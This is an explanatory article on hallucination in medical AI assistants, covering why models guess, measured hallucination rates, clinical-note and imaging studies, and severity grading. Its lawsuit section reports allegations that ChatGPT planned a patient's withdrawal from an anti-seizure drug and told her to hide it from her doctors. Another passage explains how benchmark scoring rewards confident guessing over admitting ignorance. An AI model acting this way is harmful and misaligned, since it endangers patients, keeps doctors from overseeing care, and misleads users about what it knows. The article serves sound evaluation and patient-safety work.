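# Hallucination in medical AI assistants: how clinicians and regulators check answers, sources and reasoning

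## What medical AI assistants are, and how invented statements can harm patients

Medical AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions about health, or describe medical images, in ordinary sentences. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text so that it can continue any passage plausibly. Sometimes the continuation is false, or nothing in the patient's record, the image or the medical literature supports it. Such a statement is usually called a hallucination, and sometimes a confabulation. The main problem is that it reads exactly like the correct statements around it.

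### The products and the people who use them

Members of the public mostly put their health questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, which their makers did not build as medical products. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, by the doctor and columnist Houston (2026), describes a test of these five in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

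Doctors, pharmacists and nurses also have reference tools made for them. Typical questions concern a dose, an interaction between two drugs or the current guideline for a condition. Many of these tools search a collection of articles or drug labels before the model writes its answer. Some developers also adapt the model itself to medicine. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) name Med-PaLM and the openly released Meditron as examples of models trained on biomedical text.

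Some models, including Google's Med-Gemini, take a medical scan as input and produce text, such as a draft radiology report. General-purpose models can also accept images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can describe an image and answer questions about it, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a listing by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. The listing covers images in general, and a model that describes everyday photographs well may still misread a CT scan.

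It is hard to estimate how many people act on medical advice from these products, because counts of chatbot users do not distinguish those who ask medical questions from those who don't. Use among professionals is well documented. Kim and colleagues surveyed clinicians and researchers in several countries about the language models they use at work, and respondents reported hallucinations they had encountered when using them.

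### How a language model produces text, and why it guesses

A language model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. If the text so far is "For an adult with reduced kidney function, the dose is", a number will almost certainly follow. If the right dose occurred many times in the training text, the right number gets most of the probability. If it occurred once or never, the probability spreads over several numbers that look like doses, and the model still picks one. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases, and the model doesn't look up the dose unless the developer has added a search step.

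Better training text would help, but it would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can pick up errors from pretraining, the stage in which it fits the general patterns of language, even when every training sentence is true. Their argument compares writing a statement with a task that ought to be easier, namely labelling a given statement as valid or not. A model that cannot do the labelling will also make errors when it writes:

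$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{label}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_label is how often the model mislabels statements when it is used to sort an even mix of true statements and random errors. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For a birthday it is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and the paper argues that pretraining makes it small. When facts follow no pattern, the model labels statements little better than chance, so err_label approaches one half and the guaranteed minimum error rate approaches one.

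If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Drug doses come in round numbers, and related drugs often have similar doses. A model can learn some of this pattern, so the birthday figure does not apply directly to doses. But the adjusted dose of a rarely prescribed drug, if it is printed in only one document, seems close to the birthday case, and it is also the kind of fact a clinician is most likely to look up.

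The bound applies to the model as it leaves pretraining. Developers then train it further, and could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know" when its probabilities are spread over many answers. This works only partly, which Kalai and colleagues blame on scoring. Most benchmarks, the fixed question sets that developers compete on, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. So a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half.

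Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, which may also encourage hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

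Researchers dispute whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would leave managing and disclosing hallucinations as the practical aims. It contrasts this with the finding that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The two results are compatible, because a model that cannot be right about everything might still decline the questions it is likely to get wrong, which would greatly benefit patients.

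### Current models differ widely in how often they guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency directly. Its test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It is a general test of factual recall and not a medical one: health is one of six domains, beside law, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

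$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate therefore covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. It does not mean that half of all its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

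These rates are lower as a share of all questions, but the gap between the models remains. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an 11% rate on the remainder comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published net score of 48 implies roughly 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100, if the score is right answers minus wrong ones, as its scale suggests.

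A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test but still guessed on most of what it did not know, while Gemini 4 Argon got fewer than half the questions right and almost never guessed. A hospital that picks an assistant by accuracy alone could end up with one that guesses more often. It should not rely on these rates alone either, because they pool all six domains, and a medical product that searches drug labels before answering may behave quite differently from the underlying model on its own.

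### Terms for describing what goes wrong

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A statement by an AI model that is false, or that the evidence, record or image does not support | A summary lists a penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the patient's record. |
| Omission | A clinically relevant fact that the output leaves out | A discharge letter leaves out the patient's blood thinner. |
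| Retrieval augmentation | Fetching documents and giving them to the model, so that it answers from them | The tool fetches the drug's label before it answers a question about the dose. |
| Reasoning trace | The step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer | The model writes "low sodium, takes a diuretic, so suspect the drug" and then names a cause. |
| Verifiability | Whether a user can check a statement against something other than the model | A doctor can compare a stated potassium level with the laboratory report. |
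| Traceability | Whether someone can follow an output back to its inputs, sources, software version and steps | After a wrong report, the hospital can find out which scan and which version of the model produced it. |
| Automation bias | People's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system | A radiologist reads "no fracture" in the draft, looks less closely and signs. |

Definitions of hallucination vary, so counts depend on which one is used. Kim and colleagues include any misleading medical content, which is broader than the definition in the table. In one of their examples, which fits both definitions, a model wrongly reported an "irregular pulse" among the findings for a patient in the emergency department, and the physicians who checked its output marked the error.

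In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Bahamonde (2026) stresses that an unverified statement is not necessarily false, and that hallucinations blur the lines between what someone observed, inferred and verified. A good medical note keeps these separate. "The patient reports chest pain", "probably muscular" and "normal ECG" are different kinds of claim, but a model can state all three in the same confident tone.

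### From an invented dose to a prescription

In a hypothetical case, a patient with poor kidney function needs a drug for an infection. The drug's label gives a dose of 250 mg once a day for such patients, but a reference tool gives 500 mg twice a day, four times the daily dose on the label.

1. The doctor reads the answer. She could stop the error here, provided she sees the label's dosing table for reduced kidney function. A link to the label does not help if she leaves it unopened, and she has little reason to open it, because 500 mg twice a day is the ordinary adult dose and looks familiar.
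2. She enters the order. The prescribing software can compare the dose with a stored maximum, but this dose lies within the adult range. An alert appears only if the software also holds a recent kidney test and a rule that connects the two.
3. The pharmacist reviews the order and probably has the best chance of catching the mistake. He needs the kidney result and the reason for the prescription. It would also help him to know that the number came from an AI tool, and the order does not show that.
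4. The nurse checks the drug, dose and patient against the order, and everything matches. To find the error she would have to repeat the pharmacist's work with the same kidney result and dosing table.
5. The patient takes the drug. An earlier prescription with a lower dose might prompt a question, but patients often lack the expertise to judge medical advice, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Once the doctor has typed it in, the invented number looks like her own decision. Everyone who checks it afterwards treats it as a doctor's judgement, which usually deserves some deference. The error is therefore easiest to catch before she types it in, by checking the number against the right table in the label.

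### From an invented finding to a needless procedure

In a second hypothetical case, a model drafts the report for an abdominal CT scan and describes a thickened stretch of bowel wall, a possible sign of cancer, where the bowel is normal. The radiologist who signs the report can catch the error by looking at the bowel herself. She needs the draft to give a location, such as an image number or a mark on the scan. If it says only "thickening of the colon", she has to search hundreds of images for something that isn't there. Automation bias makes her more likely to accept the error, especially if she reads the draft before she looks at the scan.

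If the radiologist signs the report, the family doctor receives only the text. He can't easily challenge it unless he can see an earlier scan, or a second radiologist's reading, that shows a normal bowel. He refers the patient for a colonoscopy, in which a specialist passes a camera through the bowel, with a small risk of bleeding or perforation. The specialist could still cancel the procedure after reviewing the CT images with a radiologist, but there is pressure to act quickly when a patient is referred for suspected cancer.

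Whether doctors discover an invented finding before a procedure depends on the procedure. A doctor who wants to put a needle into a lung nodule must first find the nodule on an image, so he would discover beforehand that an invented one isn't there. A colonoscopy is itself a search, so doctors learn that the finding is absent only after the patient has undergone the procedure. Even then, the hospital may record it as an ordinary false alarm. To learn that the model invented the finding, someone would need the original draft, the software version and the radiologist's edits together.

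### Documented harm

Reports of actual injury exist, but the ones that drew attention in 2026 come from lawsuits over a public chatbot, not a clinician's reference tool or a model that reads scans. The central claims in those lawsuits are allegations.

The gravest case is that of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in California on 27 October. Their complaint says that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 mg to zero, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the allegation that ChatGPT designed the schedule. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with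 her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) gives the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and reports that doctors called the reduction unsafe and that the chatbot had reassured her about warning signs. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death. OpenAI responded that newer versions better recognise situations that need urgent attention, as גואטה (2026) reports in *אל תספרי לרופא* (Hebrew for "Don't tell the doctor") for the Israeli site ynet.

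In July 2026, a Florida pastor also sued OpenAI. He claims that ChatGPT's advice kept him from seeking treatment (ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, 2026) and nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another lawsuit, which concerns advice on psychiatric treatment.

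Hallucination may not be the right word for all of this. A false assurance that a warning sign is harmless would qualify, but a plan to stop a drug is bad advice, which can be dangerous even if every factual sentence in it is true. The Wan case also differs from the hypothetical prescription in who could check the chatbot's output. If the complaint is accurate, no doctor saw the plan and no pharmacist had a new order to review, so only the patient who had asked for the advice could have checked it.

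## Measuring how often answers to clinical questions contain invented content

Anyone who chooses or supervises a medical AI assistant needs to know how often it invents content, which lawsuits can't show because they describe single cases. Published estimates range from about 1% to over 60%, and much of that spread comes from decisions researchers make before they start counting.

### What researchers decide before they count

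To measure how often answers contain invented content, clinicians and regulators first have to choose a unit, such as the sentence or the whole note. If one sentence in a 30-sentence clinical note contains an invented allergy, the hallucination rate for that note is about 3% when counted by sentence and 100% when counted by note. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the unit to interpret the percentage.

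Evaluators also need a reference standard to compare each statement with. A consultation summary is easy to check because the transcript either supports a sentence or doesn't. Open questions about treatment are harder because experts disagree about the right answer. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on orthodontic questions, cite an earlier chatbot comparison that used three orthodontists as the benchmark. The three agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. To avoid this problem, Allaf and Ozcan made some of their questions about appliances and protocols that do not exist, so that any confident, detailed description of them would be a hallucination.

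Doctors' time is expensive, so many studies use fixed rules or a second language model to judge answers instead, and rules can misjudge answers badly. One of Allaf and Ozcan's rules flagged 53 answers that contained several numbers and few or no verified citations to support them. When the two orthodontists read these answers, they found an incorrect value in only 9. Another 36 had acceptable numbers without a source, and they could not settle the other 8. Counting every flagged answer as a numerical error would have given almost six times as many errors as the orthodontists found.

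Finally, researchers decide whether to grade errors by severity. Most published rates don't account for severity, so an untraceable reference counts the same as an invented dose.

### A sentence-by-sentence count in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, made all of these choices explicit. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock primary care ones. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note sentence by sentence and labelled a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They also labelled a clinically relevant transcript sentence as an omission if the note left it out. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

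The framework sorts both kinds of error further. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Type of error | Definition | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: fabrication | The transcript contains no evidence for the information | The note records a normal chest examination that nobody carried out. | 43% of hallucinations |
| Hallucination: negation | The note denies a clinically relevant fact | The patient reports chest pain, and the note records "no chest pain". | 30% |
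| Hallucination: contextual | The note mixes topics that were unrelated | The dose of one drug appears beside another. | 17% |
| Hallucination: causality | The note gives a cause that the transcript does not support | The note blames a headache on stress, which nobody suggested. | 10% |
| Omission: current issues | A detail of the present problem is missing | The note leaves out when the pain began. | 55% of major omissions |
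| Omission: background | Past illness, medication, allergies, family or social history is missing | The note leaves out a penicillin allergy. | 35% |
| Omission: information and plan | An explanation or part of the plan is missing | The note leaves out the advice to return if a fever develops. | 10% |

Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors graded 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it. The notes wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and the doctors graded 286 of those omissions (17%) as major.

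These two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. A transcript is almost four times as long as its note and presumably contains greetings and repetition that no note should keep, which makes the omission rate look small. Counting errors per note is fairer. The 450 notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each.

Asgari and colleagues found an average of 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations per note. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of hallucinations are major. This is true of individual errors, but because major omissions are more common, a doctor who checks a draft only for invented statements would miss most of the serious errors, and she can't find omissions by reading the note alone.

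### Grading severity

After the split into major and minor, the framework grades the major errors again with a method from medical device safety. It combines how bad the outcome could be with how likely the error is. The outcome classes depend on the injury and on the number of patients:

| Class | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
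| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with quick recovery expected, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery expected, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, or minor upset |
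| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or minor upset | – |

The framework uses "major" in two ways. A major error could change care, while a major outcome includes the death of a patient. The number of patients affected matters a lot for software, because a tool that makes the same mistake in many notes moves up a class.

Likelihood ranges from "very low" (an error in under 1% of notes) through "medium" (10% to 60%) to "very high" (over 90%). The samples are too small to measure the lowest rates reliably, because Asgari and colleagues tested each of 18 software configurations on 25 consultations, and one error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%. The best configuration for major omissions produced none, which is encouraging, but a tool that makes such an omission in 11% of notes would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing 25 notes without one.

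The number of hallucinations varied widely between configurations. One produced 9 in its 25 notes. Another, which had the model list facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list, produced 54. The best had only a handful. In a further experiment, notes written by doctors had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions. The 1.47% rate is therefore an average over good and bad versions of the software, and it seems to include the doctors' notes too, since 18 times 25 is 450. It also covers only one model, from 2023, and every author worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

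### From a sentence rate to a note rate

A doctor signs notes, not sentences. If every sentence had the same 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one hallucination would be

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{n}$$

The notes averaged 29 sentences. In a 30-sentence note, the chance that no sentence contains a hallucination is 0.9853³⁰, or 0.64, so about 36% of such notes would contain at least one. Major hallucinations, which could change the patient's care, appeared in 0.65% of sentences, so by the same calculation 18% of notes would contain at least one. A doctor who signs ten such notes a day should expect about two to contain a major hallucination.

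The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the model has wrongly written that the patient has diabetes, a false sentence about blood sugar may well follow. Some consultations are harder to summarise than others, and the software version also matters. The fact-list configuration produced under 6% of the notes but 28% of the hallucinations, and excluding it lowers the estimate for a 30-sentence note from 36% to about 29%.

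When errors cluster, they affect fewer notes, so 36% is probably too high for this set. The average implies that at most 42% of the notes had a hallucination, which would be the share if each one fell in a different note. If hallucinations had always come in threes, the share would have been 14%.

Counting whole documents avoids the problem. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that, of 100 emergency department discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% contained omissions, and only 33% were free of errors. The 42% is close to the 36% above, but the documents and judges were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

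### Tests that plant a false detail in the question

In these counts, the model worked from source material that was presumably mostly true. A planted-error test checks how the model responds to a false detail. The researcher adds one invented detail to an ordinary case, such as a raised value for a blood marker that does not exist, and asks the model for an assessment. The model passes if it questions or ignores the marker, and fails if it explains what the raised value means for the patient.

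Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5. The model adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a single prompt written to reduce the problem lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

An earlier study of several models by the same group, published in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, found that a warning prompt lowered the average rate much less, from 65.9% to 44.2%. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a review with some of the same authors, cites a figure of up to 82% for detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs.

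The fall to 7.67% is large enough that anyone deploying such a model should try a similar prompt. They should also check whether the prompt makes the model too suspicious of unfamiliar details, since it might then reject a rare drug or a new laboratory test that does exist. A test in which every case contains a fabrication cannot detect this error, so it would need control cases with details that are obscure but true. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the rate for the models of late 2026 could be much higher or lower.

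*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classifies the *Communications Medicine* study as not mimicking the real world because the study deliberately misrepresents the case. Doctors rarely do that, but false details do get into records by accident, such as when dictation software mishears a drug name or someone files a potassium result under the wrong patient. A misheard name may refer to something that does not exist, like the details planted in the study. The misfiled potassium result is real and plausible, so a model cannot recognise it as false from medical knowledge alone. In that respect, the planted errors may be easier to catch than many real ones.

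How much a planted-error rate matters in practice depends on how many real questions contain a false detail. The orthodontic audit allows a rough calculation, because 45 of its 100 questions contained something invented and 55 did not. An answer contained an error that could alter a treatment decision in 26.7% of cases when the question had a planted element, and in 1.8% when it did not. If *f* is the share of questions with a false detail, the overall rate is

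$$26.7\%\cdot f + 1.8\%\cdot(1-f)$$

With *f* at 45%, as in the audit, this gives 13%. If one in twenty real questions contains a false detail, it gives 3%. The 3% figure may be too low, because the audit's rule for detecting invented protocols applied only to questions with a planted element, so it would have missed any protocols a model invented unprompted.

### General models against medical ones

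Kim and colleagues found that models with extra medical training tended to invent content more often than general models. They tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information. The median general model gave a hallucination-free response 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. The test statistic they report implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

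This is good evidence that a buyer shouldn't take the word "medical" in a product's name as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues go further and argue that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that models gain in large-scale pretraining, not from narrow specialisation. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the two groups are different models that can also differ in size, age and developer. A better test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

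Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before it answers, significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of correct responses rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so its error rate fell by at least three quarters. A lower error rate does not show that the displayed steps are how the model actually reached its answer.

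By contrast, Asgari and colleagues' fact-list configuration, which also used a chain-of-thought prompt, produced six times as many hallucinations as an ordinary structured prompt. Attributing the increase to the prompt alone would be too simple.

A hard diagnostic question requires the model to reason, whereas a note mainly has to follow a transcript closely, and writing an intermediate list adds a step where details can be lost or changed. Step-by-step prompting is therefore worth testing on the specific task before anyone relies on it.

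Physicians who audited the output for Kim and colleagues attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge. In the clinical notes, by contrast, unsupported causes made up 10% of hallucinations.

In Kim and colleagues' survey of 70 clinicians, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. The first figure is the share of clinicians who had ever met a hallucination, not the share of answers that contained one. If 1% of answers contained a noticeable hallucination, about 92% of clinicians would have met one after 250 answers each, so the survey is compatible with either a low or a high rate per answer. The sample is also small, and clinicians who have met a hallucination may be more willing to answer a survey about them. Neither percentage corresponds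 to a whole number of people out of 70, so the number who answered these two questions was probably not exactly 70. The survey does show that clinicians notice hallucinations at work, but it leaves out any they missed.

### Medical chatbots on a public store

The public can also use customised medical chatbots on OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish one. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 of them in January 2026 and tested 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and the 250 with the fewest. They put a clinical scenario from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to each chatbot five times.

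Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots had low factual accuracy, defined as a score below 0.8 from a language model acting as judge. This is the share of chatbots, not of answers, and it depends on the cut-off. The average score was 0.92. Testing with a single exam-style scenario also gives little evidence of how a chatbot handles drug doses or a worried parent.

The more useful finding is probably that a chatbot's popularity did not predict its accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the correlation between the number of conversations and the accuracy score was −0.03, and reviews were no better a guide. About 91% of all the medical chatbots had no ratings. Ogundoyin and colleagues also ran ten openly released medical models, whose answers varied less from one attempt to the next but were less accurate. Getting the same reply to a repeated question is therefore weak evidence that the reply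 is true.

### Why a rate does not measure risk

Allaf and Ozcan designed their orthodontic audit to test whether the usual hallucination rate tracks clinical danger. Five models answered the same 100 questions, for a total of 500 answers. The researchers sorted errors into three tiers according to what a clinician who believed them might do.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
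| Clinical | An invented protocol, an outdated clinical claim or a wrong number, which could alter a treatment decision | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational | An invented appliance, which could waste time or money | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic | An untraceable citation or a misattributed discovery, which makes checking harder | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any hallucination | At least one of the above, or another unsupported claim | 449 (89.8%) |

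Almost 90% of answers contained a hallucination, but only 13% contained one that could change treatment. The 90% figure partly reflects the checking method, which counted 78 answers as hallucinated only because the automatic lookup of a citation had failed. A stricter definition lowers the figure to 74.2%.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks safest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 73%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 had the highest, at 100%. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer and Claude 3.0, so Llama had far more chances to produce an untraceable one. In the clinical tier, the five models' rates ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They may still differ in safety, because 100 questions gave only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of six percentage points.

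There are reasonable objections to the tiers. Allaf and Ozcan drew the boundaries themselves, and no outside group validated them. They class an invented trial as only an obstacle to checking, yet a doctor might change a treatment because of it. They tried six different boundaries, and the overall rate was always between 2.1 and 7.9 times the clinical one, so there was a gap under every definition, but its size depended partly on the definition used. The tier also depended heavily on the question. Among questions with a planted element, 70% of answers about skull measurements and biomechanics reached the clinical tier, while none of those about cases and landmark studies did, because the scheme puts invented people and trials in the epistemic tier. Nobody acted on any of the answers, so the audit measures only potential consequences.

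Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a cheaper approach that needs no clinician. A program searches each answer for risky language: instructions to start, stop or change a treatment, warnings against a drug, doses, advice about urgency, names of high-risk drugs such as insulin, and overconfident wording. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand. Discouraging someone from seeking care, for instance, weighs more than a general remark about urgency. The score of an answer *x* is

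$$\text{RSHS}(x)=\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{p} w_{k,p}\, n(p,x)}{1+\log(1+|x|)}$$

Here *n*(*p*, *x*) indicates whether phrase *p* from category *k* appears, *w* is its weight, and |*x*| is the length of the answer in tokens. The denominator keeps long answers from scoring high merely for their length, but the correction is small. With natural logarithms, an answer of 400 tokens scores only about a fifth lower than one of 100 tokens with the same risky phrases.

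Doshi applied the score to 200 synthetic patient questions and three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small language models far weaker than current assistants. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and the middle one in 2.5%, a difference that an accuracy score might not show. A second measure compares the meaning of the answer and the question to find risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

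Doshi makes clear that the score does not assess whether anything is true. "Go to the emergency room" raises it even if the patient is having a heart attack, and a false reassurance in unusual words might not raise it. So it can't replace a hallucination rate. If someone showed that high scores identify the dangerous answers, it could help a hospital decide which answers its clinicians should read first.

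### Why 1% and 65% can both be right

| Source | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in notes written from a transcript | 1.47% |
| Omar and colleagues | GPT-5 runs with one planted detail and a mitigation prompt | 7.67% |
| Allaf and Ozcan | Orthodontic answers with an error that could alter treatment | 13.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Responses with a hallucination, median general model | 23.4% |
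| *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* | Whole discharge summaries | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | Responses with a hallucination, median medical model | 48.7% |
| Omar and colleagues | GPT-5 runs with one planted detail and no mitigation prompt | 65% |
| Allaf and Ozcan | Orthodontic answers with any unsupported element | 89.8% |

In tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, invented content appeared in 1.47% of sentences, 42% of discharge summaries and 53% of cases with a planted error. The models differ somewhat, but most of the variation comes from the unit counted and the task tested. Artificial Analysis uses another denominator, which excludes correctly answered questions. Two different rates conflict only if they are based on the same unit, similar material and the same standard. A buyer who receives a single percentage from a vendor should ask for the number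 of errors, the number of units and a few examples of the errors.

Studies often don't measure how frequently a model invents content. Adiniaev and colleagues searched for studies of language models in the care of people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, published from January 2023 to April 2026. Only two of the eleven studies that met their criteria had measured hallucination. In one, GPT-4 invented 3 cognitive test scores while extracting scores from about 700 clinical notes, and Meta's older LLaMA-2 invented 27. The comparison favoured GPT-4 because the reference answers were GPT-4's own output after human correction. The other study found no fabricated answers among 60 replies to caregivers' questions, but a model that fabricates almost 5% of its answers would still have a one in twenty chance of producing that result.

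The other nine mostly reported accuracy in classifying scans, readability, or experts' ratings of quality. In one, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.67 out of 5 for the accuracy of its treatment guidance. Such an average can come from answers that are all slightly imprecise, or from excellent answers and one invented contraindication.

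## Testing whether findings reported from medical images are really there

A doctor can check each sentence of a consultation note against the transcript, but a medical image has no transcript. Radiologists sometimes disagree about whether a chest X-ray shows early pneumonia, and a doctor from another specialty may not be able to tell. Researchers therefore also test models indirectly, by changing the image or the question and seeing whether the model's description changes too.

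### How a model turns an image into a description

A model that accepts images has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers. The language model receives these numbers together with the tokens of the question, and writes its answer as it does for text alone. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google built Med-Gemini this way. Google trained separate encoders for flat images and for CT scans, and fed the slices of a CT scan to the model as if they were frames of a video.

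Each word of a model's answer depends on both the image and the text so far, and the text can dominate. For example, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the test question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The question assumes there is a fracture, so the model is likely to name one whatever the image shows. Similarly, if many training reports mention fluid around the lung, the model is likely to mention it in new reports too.

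Asadi and colleagues suspect that training encourages this. Developers reward the model for predicting the right words, and when it can predict them from the question and general medical knowledge alone, it can learn to ignore the image. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine the models' internal workings.

### Kinds of error in an image report

| Error | Hypothetical example |
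|---|---|
| Invented finding | The report describes a nodule in a clear lung. |
| Wrong location or side | The nodule is in the left lung, and the report places it in the right. |
| Wrong type of scan or body region | The report describes a CT scan of a knee as one of an elbow. |
| Invented comparison | The report calls a nodule "unchanged", but the model received no earlier scan. |

Doctors will usually notice if a report confuses a knee with an elbow, but an invented comparison with an earlier scan is much harder to spot. It can do harm because a stable nodule worries doctors less than a new one. Radiologists routinely write such comparisons, and one human report that Yang and colleagues reproduce describes brain changes as stable since 2015. A model trained on reports like that may well produce the phrase when it has no earlier scan. The current image can't confirm the comparison, so the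 hospital has to check whether the software received the earlier scan. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) sorts errors on chest X-rays into eight types, including wrong side, but has no type for invented comparisons, so its counts don't show how common these are.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of errors for all scan types that combines three existing schemes. The first classifies errors by origin, either faulty training data or fabrication by the model. The second covers errors specific to nuclear medicine, such as a false bright spot on a PET scan that looks like spreading cancer. The third grades severity in five tiers, from minor to catastrophic. The paper does not test the combined taxonomy on real reports.

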